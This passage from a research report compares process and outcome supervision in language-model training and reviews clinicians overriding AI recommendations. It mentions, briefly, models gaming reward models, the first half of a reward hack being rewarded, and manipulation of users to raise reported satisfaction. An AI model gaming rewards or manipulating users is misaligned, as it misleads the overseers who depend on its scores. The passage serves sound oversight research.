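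Pinball was one of those two and the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey points out that the programs had only samples of human play and learned to copy them imperfectly. There were 380 recorded pinball games, so q = 0.01 leaves about four to learn from, and a small q also weakens the guarantee.

Repeated decisions cause a more basic problem. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps and people take each step 1% of the time, independently of the others. They would complete the plan once in 10²⁰ attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately at each step could take every step with certainty. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but assumes that costs are independent. That assumption would be hard to defend for steps that do harm only in combination, such as fitting the same faulty controller to both of a hospital's generators.

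Designers can restore the original guarantee by applying the limit once, to whole plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then carry out any plan at most 100 times as often as people do, so the ten-step plan would remain practically impossible. A brilliant game of Go would also be practically impossible if it included three moves that each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played by a person. The quantilizer would play at the level of the best 1% of its imitator's games, which would still be far below superhuman chess if the imitator were Maia.

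## What happens when language models are rewarded for steps instead of answers

People who train language models also have to decide whether to judge single steps or whole results. In 2023 OpenAI reported that judging steps made a model better at mathematics and easier to oversee. If that were true in general, limiting an AI to steps that people accept might not reduce its performance. But researchers call two different practices "process supervision", and OpenAI tested only one.

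### Marking steps and endorsing them

OpenAI tested a practice in which someone marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. That person may know the final answer, and may even judge a step by whether it leads there. Stuhlmüller and Byun defended a different practice, which MONA turns into a training method. In it, an overseer endorses a step in advance because it looks useful, and the outcome doesn't affect training.

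Suppose a model solving an equation makes a strange substitution that leads to the right answer six lines later. A marker who has the whole solution can follow the substitution to the end and mark it correct. An overseer who sees only the substitution may find no point in it and withhold approval, which teaches the model to avoid a step that worked.

Marking steps adds to the information from the final answer by showing where a wrong solution went wrong, while endorsing steps in advance removes the final answer from training. We therefore can't use an experiment in which marks raise accuracy to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose if training ignored results.

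In the first large comparison of rewarding steps and rewarding answers, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) note that a person grading a step can evaluate the step itself or defer to how it turned out. They give computer chip layout as an example of where this difference would matter. A program can improve a layout by measuring power consumption and area, but someone who had to approve each placement would need detailed expertise in chip design.

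### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. One version was trained to imitate the written solutions, so it learned from every step. Another attempted the problems and learned from the attempts that reached the right answer, regardless of the reasoning.

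Each model then tried every test problem 96 times. The researchers chose one attempt either by majority vote on the final answer or with a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions. For each system, people also checked the reasoning in 200 solutions that had the right final answer.

| Training | How the researchers chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
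|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained on answers and models trained on written solutions got almost the same share of final answers right, and training on answers needed far less human work. The gap was larger when the reasoning also had to be sound. With majority voting, the model trained on answers met that standard on about 61% of problems, compared with about 69% for the model trained on written solutions. In one case, the model trained on answers reached the right number of face masks by stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

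The reasoning error figures are noisy because the graders often disagreed. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both graders saw it, and rises to 31.7% if one grader is enough. The ranges for the two majority-vote systems overlap.

Sound reasoning also seemed to help the system decline problems it would have gotten wrong. When it could decline the 30% of problems it was least confident about, the model in the last row cut its wrong answers from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction was about threefold for the model trained only on right answers.

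The scores of the reward model trained on answer labels agreed with those labels only 77% of the time, but agreed with people's marks on individual steps 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn against expecting the same result in other domains, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user can raise the user's reported satisfaction.

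The graders took results into account when they marked these steps. They had the correct solution, and they counted any step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer as a "major mistake".

### Step marks on harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more marks. Their models were built from GPT-4, and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition-style problems. They trained only the reward models and did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. They then tested how often the solution each reward model scored highest, out of many, had the right answer.

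The step-trained reward model learned from about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the solution. A ten-step solution with an estimate of 0.95 for every step scores about 0.60. If one estimate drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.06.

The reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than majority voting. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 survey of such techniques, estimates the gain from rewarding steps at about 8%. On 234 questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, which the models can't have seen in training, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and majority voting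 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test with small models. They used the large step-trained model to label one set of solutions in different ways. Small models trained on step labels still did best, followed by those trained on labels for whether the whole solution was sound, and then those trained on labels based on the final answer. Some of the advantage of step labels therefore came from catching solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

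"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes its disagreement with Uesato and colleagues to how many steps were labeled. In its small-model tests, a few step labels worked about as well as many answer labels, and step labels worked better only when there were many of them.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", meaning that the safer method also performed better. It also said it was unknown how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

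The claim is well supported for the steps OpenAI marked. But the people marking them knew the final answers, and the researchers mostly gave them convincing solutions with answers already known to be wrong. The reward model also only picked from solutions another model had written, so nothing in the experiment pushed a model towards strategies people would find strange.

An early phase of the project came closer to endorsement in advance. People chose among several possible next steps, or wrote their own if all the suggestions were bad, and the solution continued from a step they had approved. Lightman and colleagues found that solutions often got stuck in long runs of steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". About 85% of the solutions from this phase still ended correctly, but the team switched to marking finished solutions. The marking rules kept some of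 the same problem, since people could mark a step down for being "unreasonable" as well as for being wrong. The researchers got the best results when they counted ambiguous steps as good.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how it trained a leading reasoning model largely on checkable final answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the developers of OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 had not published comparable details. DeepSeek's paper is therefore the best public record of why a laboratory decided against step rewards.

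DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program checked the answers, and another part of the reward required the model to put its reasoning between fixed markers. The training method then compared each solution's reward with the others in its group:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and the format is always right. The correct solutions then get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Every step in a solution gets the same credit, even if it was useless or wrong. Training strengthens whatever appears more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Training with this crude signal raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

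DeepSeek tried rewarding steps but abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons DeepSeek gave. Outside well-defined mathematics problems, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. If a trained model does the judging, the model under training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the judge needs repeated and expensive retraining.

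The last reason is consistent with Lightman and colleagues' findings. A reward model can be good at choosing among existing solutions and still be a poor target for training, because training pushes the model toward solutions that the reward model scores too highly. DeepSeek rejected learned judges of answers for the same reason, so its choice was at least as much about using rules that a model can't easily fool as about rewarding answers instead of steps.

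DeepSeek also suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model, so it gave R1-Zero no human-written solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero's designers made a similar argument about human games. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the final model, R1, first on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that included a small extra reward for staying in one language.

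| Test | R1-Zero | After human-like examples and reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The more readable model was worse at mathematics and science but much better at programming. The table doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because the examples also taught other things and later stages added more data. DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly, a much smaller loss than the legibility tax in the prover-verifier games. But requiring a model to use one language restricts it far less than requiring it to write solutions a verifier can check. Allowing only steps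 a person would endorse is stricter still.

### Whether answers contain enough information

Feedback on only a model's final answer doesn't identify which steps made it right or wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under a standard condition, learning from this feedback is no harder than learning from feedback on each step, apart from a factor that grows moderately with the number of steps. Researchers had long assumed that it was much harder.

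One method starts with records of past attempts that give only a total score for each. It estimates scores for the individual steps that add up as closely as possible to those totals, then trains on the estimates as if someone had supplied them. The obvious danger is that an estimate that is too high for one step and one that is too low for another can still add up to the right total.

Wrong scores for individual steps need not lead a model to choose the wrong plan. Suppose the first step is A or B, the second is C or D, and A and B lead to the same situation. The records include all four combinations, and the estimated total for each must be right. If the estimate for A is 1 too high, the estimates for C and D must each be 1 too low to keep the totals for A–C and A–D right. The estimate for B must then also be 1 too high. These errors cancel in every plan, so a model that picks the plan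 with the highest total still picks correctly.

The main condition is *coverage*. The records must include, often enough, each situation and action that a better strategy would use, but not necessarily in the same sequence. In a task with ten steps and two options at each, random attempts include any given option half the time but any given sequence only once in 1,024 attempts on average. The theorem only requires the records to cover the individual options. Its guarantee still weakens as tasks get longer, and doubling the number of steps can require up to eight times as many records.

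Language models fit this condition badly. For a model that writes one word at a time, the situation includes everything it has written so far, so two solutions that begin differently never reach the same situation. In the small example, C after A would be a different step from C after B, and the totals would no longer link the estimates. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering steps then amounts to covering whole sequences, which can take an enormous amount of data.

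The theorem also assumes that someone collected the records beforehand. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) later studied models that gather their own experience and found that final results are again enough under a related condition. But they also constructed a two-step task where learning from final results alone takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. Doubling the number of features that determine the reward roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed with step rewards, but roughly squares it with only final results.

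Both papers suggest that DeepSeek's choice needn't waste much information in favourable cases. Neither can measure what is lost by requiring human endorsement, because both assume that step scores and totals reflect the true value of what the model did. An overseer who doesn't understand why a step is good will score it wrongly, and more data won't correct that error.

### Step marks that come from results

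Researchers still score individual steps, but often without human graders. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), a method called Math-Shepherd scores a step by having a model finish the solution several times from that point. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a score of 0.75.

Jia and colleagues showed that rewarding a model with the sum of the predicted final results after each step can train it to choose the wrong plan. Suppose plan A earns 1 if both its steps are done well, but the model currently handles the second step badly, so it averages only 0.5 after taking the first. Plan B also has two steps and reliably earns 0.8. Adding the predictions after each step gives A 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and B 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so training prefers B, the worse plan. Rewarding each step for how much it *improves* the prediction fixes this. If the prediction at the start was 0.65, A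 gets −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 and B gets 0.15 + 0 = 0.15, so training prefers A.

Scoring each step by the final results it leads to can reward a step that looks unpromising at first but eventually works, whether or not a person would have approved of it. This would reward something like AlphaGo's Move 37, but it would also reward the first half of a successful reward hack. For that reason, MONA relies on forecasts instead of final results.

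Other researchers are trying to use programs to score each step. LeanPRM uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a model that verifies proofs written in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that any model trained to judge steps can be gamed in the same way as one trained to judge answers, and proposes simple programs that check each step's form instead. Such a program could confirm that a step meant to return a list of numbers does return one, but it couldn't check whether asking for that list was a good idea.

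Learned judges have also struggled on problems unlike those they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-reward models typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. Lightman and colleagues reported better results on exams, but those exams differed only modestly from the training problems.

When AI agents browse, buy things or write email, even a careful grader may not know whether an action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that researchers have to estimate this from how the task turns out. Much of what is now called process supervision therefore still judges steps by their outcomes, so its success is not evidence that a model can do well when overseers approve steps without seeing results.

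### Tasks where nobody can check the answer

Training on answers works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on such tasks and on open-ended ones. For their first tests, they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

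This evidence is early and doesn't show that training on checkable answers caused the gap, which may also arise because open-ended research is longer and messier than most tests. The reviewers' opinion was the only result available, so an excellent idea that no reviewer could recognise would have counted as a failure, though nothing suggests that this happened.

DeepSeek's figures for R1 show that training can improve a model's reasoning or its answers to general requests while doing little for the other. The first round of reinforcement learning, which concentrated on reasoning, raised R1's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On AlpacaEval, where another language model compares answers to general requests, the score rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%. On ArenaHard, a similar test, it fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. The last round added a reward model trained on preferences between answers. The AIME score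 then barely changed, while AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and ArenaHard from 75.6% to 92.3%.

Those last gains may partly reflect skill at getting high scores from a judge. When DeepSeek trained for too long on the preference reward, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. The company therefore used that reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. DeepSeek calls training at scale an open problem for tasks, such as writing, where nobody can build a reliable reward.

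Requiring human endorsement should therefore reduce performance more on some tasks than on others. In competition mathematics, a model that had to justify each step in advance would lose a very productive source of training, even though a program could already catch most of its wrong answers. In policy advice or long research projects, it would lose less, because any measure of success is a proxy that a model can learn to exploit. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues similarly recommended feedback on results where a reliable and complete measure exists and feedback on steps elsewhere. They added that feedback on steps can compete in general only if people come to understand the tasks better, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

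## What happens when clinicians override AI recommendations

Hospitals already let doctors override AI recommendations. Researchers can count good and bad overrides in diagnosis, but in treatment they mostly have to estimate them. If a radiologist rejects an AI diagnosis of a broken wrist, a specialist can look at the X-ray again and decide whether the radiologist was right. When an intensive-care doctor refuses a recommended dose, the patient gets a different one, so nobody sees what the refused dose would have done.

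### Whether doctors and AI do better together

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI screening, a program marked anything suspicious and scored each mammogram's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists still made the final decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading work by 44%.

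The trial's main outcome was *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues give the ratio of the two rates as 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The drop could be due to chance, but the rate is unlikely to have risen by 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly received a normal result.

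Radiologists in the MASAI trial performed better with AI. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether letting radiologists override the AI led to better decisions than the AI would have made by itself.

In trials of language models, doctors free to reject the model's advice have done worse than the model alone. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let some of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. According to Sánchez, the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

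AI helped doctors more in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two of them. In one, doctors managed patients better with GPT-4, though more slowly. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

All three trials measured how well doctors reasoned, not what happened to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial that followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of the rest. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. With so few failures in either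 group, a benefit would be hard to detect even if the system were useful.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but it beat both when the people were better (g = 0.46).

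In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If they are right, a human veto works worst on tasks people do poorly, which is where an AI has the most to offer.

People can fail to benefit from good advice even when they don't reject it. Agarwal and colleagues studied how 227 radiologists combined AI predictions with their own reading of chest X-rays. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and that the radiologists showed "automation neglect", meaning they gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

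In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study of brain bleeds on emergency scans, several AI services raised 293 false alarms and missed 45 bleeds. Radiologists who could see the AI's results raised 4 false alarms and missed 12 bleeds, so they were usually right when they overrode the AI. Another study of emergency scans had the opposite result.

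*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared a fracture-detection program with the reports of radiologists who could consult it. Of 567 fractures, the program found 57 that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the program missed. No fracture was missed by both, so treating every fracture that either reported would have caught all 567. By the study's other figures, this rule would have produced at most 50 false alarms among 576 cases without a fracture, compared with the radiologists' 19. Nobody recorded when the radiologists looked at the program's answer, so some of their 57 misses may not have been overrides.

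| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Finding fractures (Gurabi and colleagues) | 92.4% | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| Finding bleeding in the brain | Not measured | 90.1% | 99.5% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (in Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds (in Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |

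The 92.4% for fractures comes from an earlier group of patients, on whom the program scored only 90.7%, so the rise from 92.4% to 93.4% may have nothing to do with the AI.

### Counting good and bad overrides in breast screening

The most detailed count of overrides comes from the British screening programme, where two people read every mammogram. If they disagree, arbiters decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google program, using old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Then 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases as they would in the clinic. The researchers had more than three years of follow-up, so they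 knew which women had turned out to have cancer.

The program recommended recalling 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbiters overruled it for 2,307 of them. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer. Of those cancers, 13 were ones the original screening had caught, 28 appeared before the next screening, and 52 were found at that next screening, three years after the original.

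These numbers are enough to apply the veto formula, cH − fG. Let one unit of harm be one needless recall, with its worry, extra scans and sometimes a biopsy. The possible harm H is then 3,124, the arbiters stopped a share c of about 0.74, and cH is 2,307. If recalling a woman with cancer is worth v needless recalls, the benefit they blocked, fG, is 93v. The value of arbitration is

2,307 − 93v

which is positive as long as v is below about 25. Someone who would accept ten needless recalls to catch one of these cancers should keep the arbiters, and someone who would accept fifty should recall every woman the program flags.

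The break-even point of 25 is probably too low, because it holds only if recalls would have found all 93 cancers. Warren and colleagues could check the program's marks for 84 of them, and in 36 cases the mark was in the wrong place. If we count only correctly marked cancers and assume the other nine were similar, the arbiters blocked about 53 useful recalls, and the break-even point rises to about 43. Even for those 53, nobody knows whether further tests would have found the cancer that early.

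The arbiters handled the program's most unusual advice badly, which the averages don't show. Of 371 cancers that the original screening had missed, the program flagged about 105. The arbiters overruled it on 80 of those, or about 76%, nearly the same rate as for its false alarms (74%). For cancers that the original screening had caught, they overruled it on only 13 of about 330.

Before arbitration, the first reader and the program together flagged about 124 of the 371 missed cancers, compared with about 51 for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these numbers to about 31 and 21, removing most of the detections the program had added. Across all cancers, final results with the program were about as good as with two human readers, and reading took roughly 40% less time.

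The arbiters had sensible reasons for overruling the program. Three-quarters of the women with overruled cancers had earlier mammograms on file, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in that part of the study. A reader who saw no change since the last mammogram would naturally doubt the flag, particularly as the readers may have known that the program didn't use earlier images. The program also tended to mark several harmless spots alongside the cancer, and it didn't show a confidence level for each mark. Warren and colleagues suggest showing it. They also mention sending the flags with the highest confidence straight to recall, so that arbiters couldn't overrule the program where it is most likely to be right.

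In MASAI, the extra cancers were still detected after human review. The Swedish radiologists saw the program's marks while reading the mammogram, whereas the British arbiters decided cases in which the program's result differed from a human reader's. That may explain some of the difference, but the programs, the readers and the time between screenings also differed.

### Overrides by weaker and stronger doctors

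Other studies, with fewer overrides, support the view that the value of an override depends largely on the skill of the person making it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with a program on 499 images of the ear. They changed their minds 395 times and were then right 96% of the time. They rejected the program's diagnosis 104 times and were right only 33 times. The professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections and the junior residents in 8 of 48.

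Radiologists did much better in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with a brittle-bone disease. The majority of radiologists disagreed with the program in 86 cases and were right in 76 of them. Using the majority opinion helped, since one radiologist acting alone would make more mistakes.

| Study | Doctors right to override | Doctors wrong to override |
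|---|---|---|
| Breast screening (Warren and colleagues) | 2,307 | 93 |
| Ear images | 33 | Up to 71 |
| Fractures in children | 76 | 10 |

The 71 in the table is a maximum, because the program may also have been wrong in some of those cases.

Doctors may also be more likely to correct a machine's mistake than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after an AI with those who read after a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the mistake was the AI's. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final decisions were right less often when it read first (80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a person did).

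### What a falling override rate means

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots reported by an AI system in the first year after their hospitals introduced it, and 12% in the second. They might have learned that the system was usually right, or they might have stopped checking. Death rates hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring, but they wouldn't reveal a modest number of extra mistakes.

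Follow-up scans don't establish who was right when radiologists and the AI disagreed. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't reported, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

After years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the clots the system reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also tracked how often radiologists moved the cursor over the system's alerts. Agreement was highest, at 91% of reported clots, among radiologists who did this a moderate amount. It was 81% both among those who seldom did it and among those who did it most. Presumably the first group ignored the alerts and the second examined them critically, so the override rate alone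 isn't enough to distinguish the two.

A high override rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. Doctors dismiss most drug interaction and allergy warnings from prescribing software, often rightly, because the software warns about combinations that are harmless for the particular patient. The same can happen with AI alerts. Sánchez describes a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor who ignored 88% of them could have been right every time, while one who ignored 95% would have dismissed at least 7 of every 12 true alerts.

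Doctors who don't override when they should are a more serious problem. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experimenters made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product would be, so the problem should be smaller in ordinary practice. In another small study, ten British readers looking at mammograms with cancers that an AI had missed caught 71% of the cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Being able to override the AI is little help in such cases, because it has made no recommendation to reject.

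Doctors may also lose the skill they need to disagree with AI. Nineteen endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of their unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covers only three months on each side and had no control group, so other changes at the clinics may explain the drop. Professional Go players, by contrast, improved by studying programs' moves, but a busy endoscopist mostly just gets an alert.

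The law may discourage overrides as well. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who expects this may approve a recommendation she thinks is wrong, and a hospital that relies on her clinical judgement would then be getting her assessment of the legal risk instead.

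### Why an AI's doses can look wrong

In sepsis, an infection sets off a reaction that can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors give fluids to fill the blood vessels and drugs called vasopressors to tighten them. Too much fluid can flood the lungs, and too much vasopressor can starve the limbs and organs of blood. Nobody knows the best combination for a given patient.

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that learned doses from hospital records. Such a system treats each patient's stay as a series of decisions. For each decision, it uses measurements such as blood pressure and test results to describe the patient's condition, and it records the dose the doctors gave. It also records whether the patient survived. From many such histories, it estimates how good each dose is in each condition, assuming the best doses are given afterward,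 and recommends the dose with the highest estimate.

*Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* recounts that the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. That difference is enough to make many of its doses look wrong to the people who would have to give them. The form of the advice is also unfamiliar, because intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it, while systems like this one name a dose. The system's reason for a dose is a number summarising what happened to past patients, which a doctor can't check against what she knows about the body.

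The records seemed to support the system. Patients survived most often when their doctors happened to give doses close to the ones it recommended, and did worse the further the dose was from the recommendation.

### What doctors stopped in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how doctors respond to AI dosing advice. They built a mock intensive-care ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, chose doses, and then saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations. Four were safe, and two involved extreme doses that a panel of specialists considered dangerous.

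The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are included. The nurse then followed a script to argue for some of the unsafe doses, and only two doctors, both junior, gave way.

These rates are very close to those of the stricter reviewer in the example at the start of the report, who stopped 80% of the bad decisions and 30% of the good ones. But the 29% isn't a true f, because a safe dose was one that specialists found acceptable, not necessarily one better than the doctor's own. Stopping it may not have harmed the patient. The 83% has a similar weakness. Festor and colleagues chose doses that most doctors would consider inappropriate and then found that most doctors rejected them. The experiment couldn't include strange doses that would have saved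 a life, because nobody knows which doses those are.

Nineteen of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look any more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have judged the dose on sight. That works when a bad dose is extreme, as all of these were, but it would not catch a dose that looks ordinary and is wrong for the particular patient.

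A doctor's own choice can't serve as the standard either. Festor and colleagues found that doctors with the same information prescribed very different doses. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 doctors treated written cases of complicated sepsis, and without AI they chose a treatment the researchers classed as optimal only 47% of the time. The researchers' AI model also did worse on complicated cases than on others. So the doctor and the model are both least reliable in the cases where a second opinion would be most valuable.

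### How past records can overstate a benefit

OVISS, a 2025 reinforcement learning study in *JAMA* by Kalimouttou and colleagues, examined when to start vasopressin, a second drug for patients whose blood pressure stays low on the first. It used the records of more than 14,000 patients. Following the system's timing was associated with 19% lower odds of death than following the doctors' own decisions. If 30% of patients died under the doctors' decisions, 19% lower odds would correspond to a death rate of about 26%.

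No patient in the study was treated on the system's advice. The researchers used *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from old records what would have happened under different decisions. These estimates can be wrong. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can see that 500 of them are stronger. The death rate is 20% among the stronger patients and 40% among the weaker ones. Suppose also that giving a certain drug early has no effect, and that doctors give it early to 400 of the stronger patients and 100 of the weaker ones.

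| | Stronger patients | Weaker patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug given early | 400 | 100 | 80 + 40 = 120 (24%) |
| Drug not given early | 100 | 400 | 20 + 160 = 180 (36%) |

A system trained on these records would recommend the drug for every patient and predict that the death rate would fall from 30% to 24%. If the hospital followed that recommendation, 30% would still die. Until then, whenever a doctor withheld the drug from a weak patient who later died, the log would make it look as if the override had caused the death.

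The AI Clinician's encouraging result could have arisen in the same way. Doctors give unusual doses to unusually sick patients, who die more often whatever the dose. Their deaths would make departing from the AI's recommendation look dangerous.

The hidden difference in this example is large, but Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC'S of AI* that a much smaller one could explain the OVISS result. They cite its *E-value* of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor that made both early vasopressin and survival about 46% more likely could account for the whole benefit. The OVISS study had no data on several plausible factors, including which antibiotics patients got and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection.

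The system also used only 14 measurements of the patient's present condition. It could not distinguish between two patients with the same blood pressure, even if one was recovering and the other was getting worse. A doctor who overrides it because she has watched the patient decline all night is using information the system never had.

Its reward may have been faulty too. The system lost 20 points if a patient died and gained 1 point whenever the dose of noradrenaline, the first vasopressor, came down. Ignoring the small discount on later rewards, 21 such reductions would outweigh a death. Murray and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a reward in which smaller gains can never together outweigh a death.

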